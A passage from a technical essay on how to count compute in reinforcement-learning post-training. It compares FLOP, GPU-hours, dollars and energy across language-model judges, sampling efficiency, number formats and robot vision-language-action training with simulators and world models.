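The formula also omits the experiments that Faraday ran. In the later stages, each rollout had one-seventh of an H200 GPU for up to an hour, so the 80 rollouts in a step could use about 11 GPU-hours. Unlike most software tests, these experiments included training neural networks, so they could involve a lot of floating-point arithmetic. They changed the weights of small models that Falck and colleagues then discarded, but the policy learned from the results, so whether the experiments count as training compute depends on the definition.

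### Leaving scoring out openly

In *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating rollouts with a language model that can fill in words in any order. They gave each training run a budget of 10^20 FLOP, which covered the policy's rollouts, the updates and the extra passes to compute probabilities. They stated that the budget excluded reward computation, including running code in sandboxes.

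Leaving scoring compute out of the budget has little effect on the comparison in their experiments, because the scorers were rules and code tests and both ways of generating rollouts needed the same number of model evaluations. The same budget would be misleading in a comparison between a rule and a large judge. In the example run, both versions would appear to use 1.28×10^21 FLOP, although the one with the 32-billion-parameter judge used twice that.

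### Training a scorer

Training a scorer takes about 6R FLOP per token, three times as much as running it. Suppose a developer trains the 32-billion-parameter judge on 100,000 pairs of answers, with 5,000 tokens in each answer. Training on these 10^9 tokens takes 1.92×10^20 FLOP, or 15% of the compute then needed to score the example run. The developer may also have to generate the answers first. An essay on compute thresholds by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI notes that this can involve generating millions of responses, and that the compute metrics used in regulation leave out the compute for both training and running reward models.

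A small amount of training can sometimes greatly reduce the time spent on judging. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts with a probe, a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Labelling the probe's 500 training responses with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $2.43. By the same point in policy training, the larger judge had used 89,912 seconds of judging time and the probe 8,390. The probe also produced the better policy.

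*PAIR* (2026) scores each step of an agent's work from internal activations that the system has already computed. It estimates that scoring a large run this way takes 2.5 minutes, against about 107 GPU-hours with a judge model. The second figure seems to be based on each call using a full GPU for half a second. A server usually handles many calls at once, so the real gap is probably smaller, though still very large.

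### Scorers shared between runs

A trained scorer can be reused across runs. The probe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, can score later runs without new labels if they use the same kind of rubric. If every run's report includes all the compute used to train the scorer, adding up the reports will count that compute several times. Dividing it between the runs avoids this, but when the first model comes out, its developer doesn't know how many more runs will use the scorer.

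Pre-training raises the same problem on a much larger scale. If the 32-billion-parameter judge was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much as the whole example run, including the compute used to run the judge. Including pre-training in the run's total would make every other figure irrelevant. Running the judge is different because that computation wouldn't have happened without the run.

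### When the policy scores itself

A policy can also act as its own judge. If it processes each rollout again under a judging prompt, scoring takes 2N FLOP per token, the same as sampling. No separate scorer needs training, but some of the policy's updates may improve both its answers and its judging, and there is no precise way to divide the compute for those updates between the two.

Other methods score an intermediate step by having the policy continue from it several times and measuring how often the continuations succeed. Suppose each rollout in the example run has ten steps and the policy writes four continuations from each step, averaging 2,500 tokens. That adds 100,000 tokens per rollout, 20 times the rollout's length. Scoring would take 6.4×10^21 FLOP and ρ would fall to 0.125. If the policy also learned from the continuations, they would be rollouts too, and their tokens would be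 used for both sampling and scoring.

### Judges bought through an API

Many developers use another company's model as the judge, sending it rollouts through an API that charges by the token. They know how many tokens the judge read and wrote, but often not how many parameters it has, so they have no value for R in the formula.

Research papers report compute in units that can't be added together. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains research agents, lists 10,368 H100 GPU-hours for its main run and gives the judge's cost separately as an estimated API bill. Each batch of 32 questions needed 32 calls to write rubrics and 256 to score rollouts. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which evaluates 17 judges, lists tokens for judges accessed through an API and GPU-hours for self-hosted ones, so only the price in dollars covers both.

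Prices are a weak guide to computation because they include the seller's margin, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a run of 6,400 rollouts cost $18.42 with GPT-4o as the judge and $4.46 with a pair of other models. This fourfold difference in price doesn't establish a fourfold difference in FLOP. If a model's size is public, anyone can apply the formula, even when the model is used through an API. This is possible for DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the cheaper judges, because its weights are public.

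API judges can also process far more text than the policy writes. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge that clicks through the web pages a policy makes. Each assessment with GPT-5.6 Terra used about 121,560 tokens and cost $0.34. At that rate, judging all 4 million rollouts in the example run would cost about $1.3 million and use 24 times as many tokens as the rollouts contain.

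An outside estimate of a model's size may not help much. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5 has 5 trillion parameters, but the formula needs the active parameters, which could be a small fraction of that. If a developer knew only that the example run's judge had between 20 billion and 200 billion active parameters, scoring each rollout with one reading could take from 8×10^20 to 8×10^21 FLOP, and ρ could range from 0.46 down to 0.10.

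## Why operations and GPU-hours give different pictures

Sampling takes a quarter of the operations in the example run, but it can easily take most of the chip time. Suppose the run uses chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 30% utilisation during updates but only 5% during sampling:

update time = (9.6×10^20) / (0.30 × 10^15) = 3.2×10^6 seconds, or about 889 GPU-hours

sampling time = (3.2×10^20) / (0.05 × 10^15) = 6.4×10^6 seconds, or about 1,778 GPU-hours

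Sampling therefore takes two-thirds of the 2,667 GPU-hours. This split depends on the ratio between the two utilisation figures, both of which are assumptions. If utilisation is r times as high in updates as in sampling, sampling takes r / (r + 3) of the hours. Here r is 6. If sampling reached 10% utilisation, r would be 3 and each stage would take half the hours.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI article, assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The example run averages 13% over both stages, which is consistent with these ranges. However, the article's appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Across the two reinforcement learning ranges, the example run's operations would take anywhere from about 1,800 GPU-hours at 20% utilisation to about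 36,000 at 1%.

### Why sampling uses chips poorly

To generate a token, a chip has to read all the policy's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter policy takes up 16 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3×10^12 bytes per second needs about 5.3 milliseconds to read the weights, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip generating a single rollout would spend about 0.3% of its time calculating and the rest waiting for memory.

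Sampling software reduces the waiting by generating many rollouts at once, so each read of the weights produces one token for every rollout. By the same arithmetic, about 330 simultaneous rollouts would keep the chip fully occupied. In practice the chip falls well short of full use, because it also has to store and read a separate cache of earlier tokens for each rollout. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the limit on sampling speed to repeatedly loading both weights and caches.

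*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) shows how much batching can raise utilisation. On one H100, a model of roughly 9 billion parameters (a size implied by the paper's figures) generated 53 tokens per second at 0.1% utilisation without batching, and 5,695 tokens per second at 10% with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 3.3% even with batching. These measurements come from ordinary text and audio generation, but many reinforcement learning systems sample with the same software, vLLM.

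During updates, the rollouts already exist, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. The main limit is then the speed of its arithmetic.

Scoring can resemble either stage. A reward model reads a finished text in one efficient pass, as *Jet-RL* (2026) notes, but a judge that writes out its reasoning generates tokens one at a time. In the example run, the 32-billion-parameter judge uses a fifth as many operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning as to read the rollout. At 5% utilisation for writing and 30% for reading, the writing would still take 20% longer.

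Differences in rollout length also waste chip time. In synchronous training, the update can't begin until the last rollout has finished and been scored, so chips that finish their rollouts early sit idle. *Heddle* (2026) found that the longest agent rollout took more than four times as long as the median one.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, calculates this waste for chips with fixed batches of rollouts as the maximum length minus the average length, divided by the maximum. Its rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so fixed batches would have left up to 54% of the sampling capacity unused. The developers avoided this by starting a new rollout whenever one finished.

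### Measured time splits

The measured share of synchronous training time spent on sampling varies widely. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. *SRT* (2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms. Both papers propose ways to speed up sampling, which is a reason to study runs in which it was slow.

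*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower share, 49%, which rose to 58% when the workload involved longer reasoning. It attributes the lower figure to shorter responses. If updates took all the remaining time and the policy trained once on every token, a 49% share would mean that utilisation was about three times as high in updates as in sampling, while a 91% share would mean it was about 30 times as high. No single factor could therefore convert operations to hours in both cases.

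For agents, rollout time also includes waiting for tools. In *Dockerless* (2026), which trains coding agents, rollouts took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring added 41 to 180 seconds depending on the method.

An extra pass over the rollouts can also increase the operation count by a much larger percentage than the running time. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system at Apple, reports recomputing the old probabilities, which raises the count from 8N to 10N per token, or by 25%. The paper puts the combined effect of this and some other repeated work on overall performance at under 10%, because sampling was the bottleneck.

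### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, sampling and updates run at the same time on separate chips, and the policy may learn from rollouts that slightly older versions of it generated. Because the stages overlap, each stage's share of the step time means little. The number of chips assigned to each stage is easy to report, but GPU-hours calculated from it include time the chips spend waiting.

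| Run | Chips for sampling : updates | Time update chips spent waiting | Sampling's share of all chip time | Share without that waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 20 : 8 nodes | 75% | 71% | 91% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | 7 : 2 nodes | about 75% | 78% | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | 192 : 64 GPUs | 30% | 75% | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5 | 128 : 128 GPUs | 74% | 50% | 79% |

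The last column assumes that the sampling chips were never idle. The GLM-5 run looks evenly divided between sampling and updates by chip count, but the update chips were busy barely a quarter of the time.

*Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model used about 14 times as much "compute" for sampling as for updates, which matches the ratio of busy chip time in the table. For the larger model it reports a factor of five, although the same calculation gives ten. Neither figure is a ratio of operations. If sampling takes the usual 2N FLOP per token and updates take 6N, reading the factor of 14 as a ratio of FLOP would overstate that ratio by a factor of about 40.

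Better engineering can greatly reduce GPU-hours without reducing the operations. GRPO compares each rollout with its group, but *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculates each rollout's gradient as soon as that rollout has a score, without waiting for the rest of the group. It keeps two running sums, one of the gradients and one of each gradient multiplied by its rollout's score. Once the group is complete, these sums and the average and standard deviation of the scores give exactly the same update as ordinary GRPO.

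In the synchronous baseline, the update chips were idle for 49.5% of each step. With the new schedule, a coding agent reached the same benchmark score in 121 GPU-hours instead of 234. The new schedule may even use slightly more operations than systems that drop groups with identical scores, because it starts calculating gradients before anyone knows whether the scores in a group will differ.

Other changes to the schedule have similar effects. When Zhou and colleagues let the trainer use rollouts from policies up to 32 versions old instead of 16, the average step time fell from 75 to 45 seconds, with similar gains in reward per step. The Olmo 3 developers repeated a 15-day training run on improved infrastructure and reached similar performance in six days.

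To avoid waiting for slow rollouts, Chen and colleagues started more than they needed and stopped once they had enough. In the Qwen run, they discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. Some of these were unfinished, so a count of completed rollouts would miss their tokens. GPU-hours for the sampling chips would include that work.

### How number formats change the estimate

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, but newer chips can also calculate with 8-bit numbers at up to twice the speed. Many developers sample in 8-bit and update in 16-bit. Chen and colleagues describe this practice as common and used it in several of their own runs.

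The number format doesn't change the operation count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting operations equally in every format. It argues that models trained with the same number of operations differ only slightly in capability.

The hardware formula is more sensitive to number format, because the peak speed and the utilisation have to refer to the same format. NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* reports that rollouts became about 48% faster when the model used 8-bit numbers for its main layers, attention and cache. At that speed, the example run's sampling would take about 1,200 GPU-hours instead of 1,778. Utilisation would be 7.4% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 3.7% against an 8-bit peak twice as high. An outsider who doubled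 the peak but still assumed 5% utilisation would overestimate the sampling compute by 35%.

The actual speed-up is smaller than the doubling in peak speed because parts of the model still use 16-bit numbers and converting between formats takes time. When only the main layers used 8-bit numbers, NVIDIA measured a speed-up of about 15–25%.

Mixing formats can also harm training, because the sampling and training software then compute probabilities for each token that differ more. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, 8-bit sampling with 16-bit updates lowered accuracy on mathematics from 61.6% to 58.6%. Using 8-bit numbers for both stages raised it to 61.3%. Switching updates to 8-bit also changes their peak speed.

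When one chip runs jobs in different number formats at the same time, utilisation logs can't separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format for everything, and accept that this may overestimate the total. If 8-bit sampling and 16-bit updates shared chips in the example run, using the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, would raise the estimate for the updates from 9.6×10^20 to 1.92×10^21 FLOP. If the stages take turns on the chips, timing them separately avoids this problem.

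Halving the number of bits raises the peak by different factors on different chips, and sometimes not at all, so an estimator cannot assume that it doubles. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) collects manufacturers' figures in which the 16-bit peak is twice the 32-bit peak on NVIDIA's A100, four times on its L4, and the same on AMD's MI210. For the H800, Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak only 1.5 times the 16-bit one. A compute report should therefore state the peak as well as the format.

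### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compare two estimates of training compute for 23 models, one that Epoch AI made from the hardware and one it made from the parameters and tokens. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference would not be unusual.

This agreement may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The study's parameter-based method, the 6 × N × D rule, omits sampling and scoring. The study gives a typical utilisation of 20–60% for language model training, a threefold range, whereas Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning together run from 1% to 20%, a twentyfold range. Erben and colleagues themselves acknowledge that they have little insight into the reinforcement learning used to improve reasoning.

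An outsider who knows that the example run took 2,667 GPU-hours and assumes 30% utilisation throughout would estimate 2.88×10^21 FLOP. This is 2.25 times the true figure, while EU guidance allows an error of only 30%. It also differs by a factor of three from the estimate given by 6 × N × D.

Even a developer with a measured utilisation figure could make this mistake. *Planner-R1* explains that the training tool VERL reports utilisation only for policy updates, leaving out sampling and the reference model. Multiplying that figure by all the GPU-hours assumes sampling is as efficient as the updates.

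The two methods aren't always independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by an estimate of the FLOP per token, then dividing by the peak speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses 6 FLOP per active parameter. If an estimator multiplies such a utilisation figure by the peak speed and the training time, the result will be close to 6 × N × D. The methods can then agree even if the formula is wrong, so their agreement only shows that the reported figures are consistent.

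Definitions of utilisation also differ. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) includes the attention term, which the Beam report leaves out. The term made up only about 2% of the total in Beam's pre-training, but its share can be far larger in long rollouts.

The Beam report also excludes recomputation. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a program recomputes everything, the chips perform about 8N FLOP per token for an update, but the standard count is still 6N. Recomputation may explain why backward passes took three times as long as forward passes in *CaPtain* (2026), which trains a robot agent. The standard count gives a ratio of two.

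Utilisation can be hard to guess even for pre-training. Beam reached 21% on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. An outsider who calculated operations from GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, would have got roughly double the actual number.

### Choosing a unit

FLOP is the best unit for comparing the amount of calculation in runs on different hardware. Developers can estimate it before training and divide it between sampling, scoring and updates, even when these run on the same chips. But the estimate requires model details and token counts, which developers may want to keep secret. It also does not measure how long the chips were idle.

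GPU-hours are easier to check because a cloud provider has its own record of them. They also include failed rollouts, repeated calculations and any other work on the developer's chips, even if a formula leaves it out. For reasons like these, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based measurement for regulation, although they also want developers to report the parameter-based estimate. Developers need to report the chip model with GPU-hours, because a B300 has about seven times the 16-bit peak speed of an A100 and can do much more calculation in an hour.

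A cost in dollars helps readers judge who can afford a training run, and it can include GPUs, the ordinary processors that test code, and judges used through an API. At the $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the example run would cost about $4,000–8,000. Shares of spending can differ from shares of operations. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 10–23% of research and development compute spending at three AI companies, but they note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations could be higher.

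Energy is the right measure for questions about electricity supply or emissions. If each chip drew 0.7 kilowatts throughout, the example run would use about 1,900 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Chips also draw power while waiting, so the operation count alone doesn't determine energy use.

Energy use doesn't give a reliable operation count either. For BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6 × N × D could fall to as little as 0.16. They divide 6 by 38, the estimated factor by which BitNet reduces energy use, so the result reflects electricity rather than the number of operations. It also conflicts with their own advice to count operations equally in every number format.

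## Counting post-training for robot models

A robot policy outputs movements instead of text. It usually processes far more input than it outputs, and developers often freeze most of its weights, so the usual ratio of sampling compute to update compute no longer applies. Developers also train it in a simulator or on a physical robot, and a FLOP count omits most of the resources needed to run either.

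### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, usually along with the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short series of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the model runs again.

Most VLAs start with a pre-trained vision-language model as their backbone. In some, the backbone outputs movements as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, so the formulas for language models apply almost unchanged. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of converting movements to tokens, the simplest of which divides each dimension of a movement into intervals.

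Others, such as π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, add a smaller action network. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on π0.5 and describes its structure. The backbone processes the images and the instruction once and keeps intermediate results in a cache. The action network turns random numbers into a chunk of actions over several runs, using the same cache each time.

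In training, one run of the action network per example is usually enough. The training program mixes a recorded chunk, a, with random noise, ε:

noisy chunk = (1 − τ) × a + τ × ε

Each training example uses a random value of τ, the share of noise, between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict ε − a, the noise minus the recorded movement. Training covers all noise levels over many examples, so no single example has to go through all of them.

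### Where the attempts come from

Post-training normally begins with demonstrations. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation), and the policy learns to imitate the recorded movements. In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation teaches a policy little about recovering from mistakes, because the demonstrations mostly show successful attempts. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery because the policy trains on the results of its own errors.

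A robot policy can make errors with the least trouble in a simulator, a program that models the physics, draws the camera images and can check whether the task succeeded. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs 128 simulated environments in parallel. It also trains a policy on real robot arms, where attempts happen in real time and a person has to stand by.

Gao and colleagues train on recorded attempts and collect no new ones during training. Their method splits each recorded attempt wherever the gripper opens or closes and labels each segment as completed or failed. It then trains a value network to predict how much progress will follow from a given state. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to more progress than the value network predicted.

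Researchers can also improve a policy by running it inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given movement. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) do this with a frozen policy. They train a small module to choose the random numbers the policy starts from, which steers it towards better movements.

### Counting one action chunk

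Suppose a VLA has a backbone with 3 billion parameters, which reads 800 tokens of images and instructions, and an action network with 0.3 billion parameters, which runs five times on 50 tokens. The developer freezes the backbone and trains only the action network, with one run per example. For each action chunk:

sampling compute = 2 × (3×10^9) × 800 + 5 × 2 × (0.3×10^9) × 50 = 4.95×10^12 FLOP

update compute = 2 × (3×10^9) × 800 + 6 × (0.3×10^9) × 50 = 4.89×10^12 FLOP

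For a language model that trains once on everything it samples, updates take three times as many operations as sampling. Here the two are almost equal, and ρ is 0.50 if a simulator checks the result using negligible FLOP. The backbone's forward pass accounts for 97% of the operations in sampling and 98% of those in the update, although the update doesn't change the backbone.

The count therefore depends heavily on whether the training program saves the backbone's results during sampling. If it does, the update only runs the action network, and update compute falls to 9×10^10 FLOP. Saving the results requires a lot of storage, though, and it doesn't work if the program crops or recolours the images between passes to make the policy more robust.

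| Training set-up | Sampling per chunk (FLOP) | Updates per chunk (FLOP) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, one pass | 4.95×10^12 | 4.89×10^12 | 0.50 |
| Frozen backbone, results saved, one pass | 4.95×10^12 | 9×10^10 | 0.02 |
| Frozen backbone, four passes | 4.95×10^12 | 1.96×10^13 | 0.80 |
| Frozen backbone, results saved, four passes | 4.95×10^12 | 3.6×10^11 | 0.07 |
| Adapters throughout the backbone, one pass | 4.95×10^12 | 9.69×10^12 | 0.66 |
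| Whole model trained, one pass | 4.95×10^12 | 1.45×10^13 | 0.75 |

All six rows could describe the same robot learning from the same attempts. Someone who knew only the parameter count and the number of chunks could misestimate the update compute by a factor of more than 200.

The number of runs of the action network affects compute much less. Tharwat and colleagues use ten with π0. Going from five to ten in the invented case would add only 3% to sampling compute, although it could add more to the time because the runs happen one after another. Some reinforcement learning methods may also need more than one run in the update, because they rely on the probability of each action, which π0 doesn't provide exactly. Training on all five runs would raise update compute from 4.89×10^12 to 5.25×10^12 FLOP.

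How to count a frozen component depends on whether the error has to travel back through it. In one of the designs by Shi and colleagues, both the backbone and the action network are frozen, and a trainable module between them adjusts the backbone's cache. The error passes back through the action network to reach that module, so the action network takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2. The backbone comes before the module, so it needs only a forward pass. *Lost in Reconstruction* describes a similar case with a much larger frozen part. Its tokenizer is trained on how well a frozen vision-language model can infer the instruction from the movement tokens, so the error travels back through that whole model.

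A count also needs the number of times the model ran, which can't be worked out from the number of movements alone. In the π0 experiments by Tharwat and colleagues, the policy generates 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries out 20 of them before the policy runs again. The other 30 are discarded, like unused rollouts in language-model training. If the invented VLA did the same, each action carried out would take 2.5×10^11 FLOP instead of 1×10^11.

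### Simulators and world models

Physics simulators do a lot of arithmetic, but FLOP counts for training normally cover only neural networks. GPU-hours do include the simulator's work when it runs on the same chips as the networks.

The policy in *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model that controls a simulated robot by calling tools. For example, it might call one tool to locate a bowl and another to move the gripper. During sampling on RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, three of the eight H200 GPUs ran the policy, one ran the models that find objects and suggest grasps, and six ran simulators. Two of those six also ran the policy.

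Sampling took only 32% of the time on this benchmark and updates took the rest, whereas sampling took more than half the time in most of the language-model runs described earlier. This is because the prompts are long. Each call to the model becomes a separate training example with its own prompt, and the examples average 27,500 tokens. The policy generates few tokens by comparison, so the slow, token-by-token part of sampling is short.

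Li and colleagues also timed a single update, which processed 32.3 million tokens in 2.43 GPU-hours. Because they train adapters, the update takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and recomputing the old probabilities takes another 2. The total is roughly 1.7×10^18 FLOP, or 20% of what the chips could do at peak speed in that time. Applying the same 20% to the run's full 415 GPU-hours would overstate the policy's arithmetic, since about 130 of those hours went to sampling, when most of the chips were running simulation.

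Rendering can also take a lot of time without adding to the policy's operations. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a small editor that adjusts the movements proposed by a frozen VLA. The VLA uses camera images only once every five movements, so their system renders them only then and at the end of an episode. In a test that replayed recorded commands, this removed 79% of the rendering and raised the speed by 38.5%. The states, rewards and images were identical at the points where the policy needed them. The change would not affect a FLOP count for the policy.

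With a world model, the same work enters the FLOP count, because a neural network now does what the physics engine did. Its forward passes belong under sampling, since they help produce the rollout, and a classifier that judges whether the imagined attempt succeeded belongs under scoring. If the invented VLA practised in a world model with 2 billion parameters that processed 800 tokens per chunk, sampling would increase by 3.2×10^12 FLOP per chunk, and ρ would fall from 0.50 to 0.37. If the world model needed ten forward passes for each prediction, the increase would be 3.2×10^13 FLOP, and ρ would fall to 0.12. A developer who moved from a simulator to a world model would therefore report a large increase in compute, even if the policy practised as much as before.

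### Robot time and human time

Training on a real robot can be slow and laborious even when it takes very few operations. Suppose the invented VLA makes 200 practice attempts of 40 chunks each. Sampling takes 4×10^16 FLOP in total. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second could do this in about 13 minutes at 5% utilisation. If each attempt lasts a minute, the robot is busy for more than three hours, and someone has to put the objects back between attempts.

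The real-robot experiments by Xu and colleagues were about this size. Two robot arms shared a workspace, and one of them had to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. Each policy started from 40 teleoperated demonstrations and then trained on the robot, using one RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. A policy rewarded only after each successful insertion trained for 300 episodes and completed 48 of 80 test insertions. With the full reward model, a policy completed 71 of 80 after 200 episodes.

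During these episodes, an operator took over whenever a movement looked unsafe or likely to fail, and the corrected attempts joined the demonstrations that the policy kept learning from. A corrected episode is therefore partly a rollout and partly a demonstration, and counting all of it as sampling would overstate how much the policy generated. The number of episodes also doesn't show how often the operator stepped in.

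Shi and colleagues describe a procedure in which the human share of robot time is easier to calculate. The policy first attempts the task alone. An operator then controls the first third of each episode, later the first two-thirds, and finally all of it. If all four stages have the same number of equally long episodes, a person controls the robot for half of the total time. Running the policy takes fewer operations as the operator does more, so a count of FLOP alone would be lowest for the stage that requires the most human labour.

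Training a policy in a world model shifts this burden earlier. For their real-robot experiments, Tharwat and colleagues collected six hours of teleoperated play to train the world model and 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks to train the policy. After that, improving the policy on one task took 30 minutes on one A100 and no robot time. They still needed the robot for testing, and someone reset the scene by hand before each test episode.

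The simulated experiments suggest how much practice a world model can replace. One training stage has 800 iterations, each with 50 imagined attempts. An attempt lasts up to 36 chunks of four actions, so the stage can include up to 5.8 million actions. A robot performing ten actions per second would need about 160 hours to carry out that many, while the stage took about an hour on one GPU.

When attempts are hard to collect, developers also tend to reuse them. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, Tharwat and colleagues had to train in the simulator because their world model wasn't accurate enough. They made 20 updates for each new step of experience. Those updates took little compute because they changed only the small steering module, but reusing data this heavily with a large trainable policy would push ρ close to one.

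### What recent papers include in their totals

Li and colleagues report 415 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for each of two benchmarks. They separately list the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which took 39 GPU-hours for one benchmark and 84 for the other. The 415 hours include the simulators but exclude evaluation. A full test on LIBERO-Pro, a harder version of LIBERO, has 800 episodes, a third as many as the whole training run. At the pace of the training rollouts, one such test would take about 34 GPU-hours, and the paper gives full results for several versions of the policy. There is a good case for leaving out a final test because it doesn't change the policy, but the case is weaker when developers use test results to decide which version to keep.

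The total also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues used through an API. The policy was first trained on the teacher's successful demonstrations. The policy's versions of the teacher's prompts total about 710 million tokens over both benchmarks. The teacher's own prompts had longer tool descriptions, so they probably contained more tokens. Without the teacher's active parameter count, nobody outside OpenAI can convert these tokens to FLOP.

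For their simulated experiments, Xu and colleagues report that training the reward model took about 20 hours on eight H100s, or about 160 GPU-hours. They give the length of policy training only in epochs (rounds of sampling and updates). With the full reward model, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of attempts after 300 epochs, compared with 85.8% after 1,000 epochs for a policy rewarded only for finishing the task.

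Any saving in compute is below 70%, because an epoch with the reward model takes more compute. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and scores each step by comparing the current scene with the start, the goal and the previous step. If each comparison took 1,000 tokens, scoring would use 4.8×10^13 FLOP per step, nearly ten times what the invented VLA uses to sample a chunk. Whether the reward model saved any compute overall depends on the hours per epoch and on how many policies share the 160 GPU-hours it took to train.

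Preparing the reward model's training data also took compute. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to turn pictures of successful attempts into pictures of failures, for example by removing an object from the gripper. Each edited picture needed a separate request with up to 13 reference images. The 20 hours cover only one training run. Xu and colleagues compared five versions of the training schedule, which would take about 800 GPU-hours in total at 160 GPU-hours each.

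Huang and colleagues trained their editor on 112 tasks in 41.8 hours on four GPUs, or 167 GPU-hours. They also report 1.49 GPU-hours per task, but that figure applies only to someone who trains on all 112 tasks together. The files needed to run the editor take up 22.7 megabytes, so a compute count based on the editor's parameters alone would be very low. During training, the robot carried out 12.1 million actions in chunks of five, and the frozen VLA ran about 2.4 million times to propose them. At the invented case's 4.95×10^12 FLOP per chunk, sampling took 1.2×10^19 FLOP.

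A later run of the same method, with a better-optimised training program, took 36.3 GPU-hours to reach 121,250 updates. At the first run's average pace, they would have taken about 42 GPU-hours. Differences of this size in GPU-hours between two robot papers may therefore be unrelated to their methods.

Tharwat and colleagues report that a training stage on one A100 takes about an hour on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and eight hours on LIBERO. On LIBERO, generating imagined examples of earlier tasks beforehand takes another half hour on five GPUs, and this keeps the steering module from forgetting those tasks. The paper states that these figures exclude the training of the world model, the base policy and the success classifiers, because all three stay frozen and serve every task in the sequence.

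Counting only the eight hours is reasonable for someone who already has these models and wants to know what one more task will take, but less so in a comparison with a method that needs no world model. The world model used on LIBERO had been pre-trained on 2.1 million real-robot trajectories, and the eight hours exclude its developers' computation and robot time.

### Offline against online training

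Gao and colleagues compare the compute used by their offline method with that used by online reinforcement learning. They say GRPO in RLinf, an open-source training framework, takes about 175 hours on eight A100s for one of LIBERO's four task suites. Their method took about 68 hours on four RTX 4090s for all four suites. GRPO therefore takes about 1,400 GPU-hours per suite and their method an average of about 68, a ratio of about 21.

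The difference in chips makes the gap larger. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 and about 165 trillion for the RTX 4090, so the ratio between the peak capacity each method occupied is about 39.

The ratio of operations actually performed is probably smaller, because online training spends time on simulation and sampling, which use chips inefficiently. If the online run averaged 5% utilisation and the offline run 30%, the ratio would fall to about 6.5. Offline training would still use much less compute, but a paper could report a ratio anywhere from about 6.5 to 39 depending on the unit.

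Data collection is harder to account for. The online run's 175 hours include generating its own attempts. The offline method starts with previously collected successful and failed attempts, which the comparison describes only as a fixed dataset. If collecting the data for one suite took a tenth as many GPU-hours as the online run, the offline total would rise from 68 to 208 GPU-hours and the ratio would fall from 21 to about 7. Later experiments could also use the data, so counting all of its collection toward one run may be too strict.

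Labelling the failed attempts adds less compute. A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters used three frames from each segment to classify whether the robot had completed that part of the task. If each classification took 1,000 tokens, 10,000 classifications would use 1.4×10^18 FLOP, about 3% of the offline run's total at 30% utilisation.

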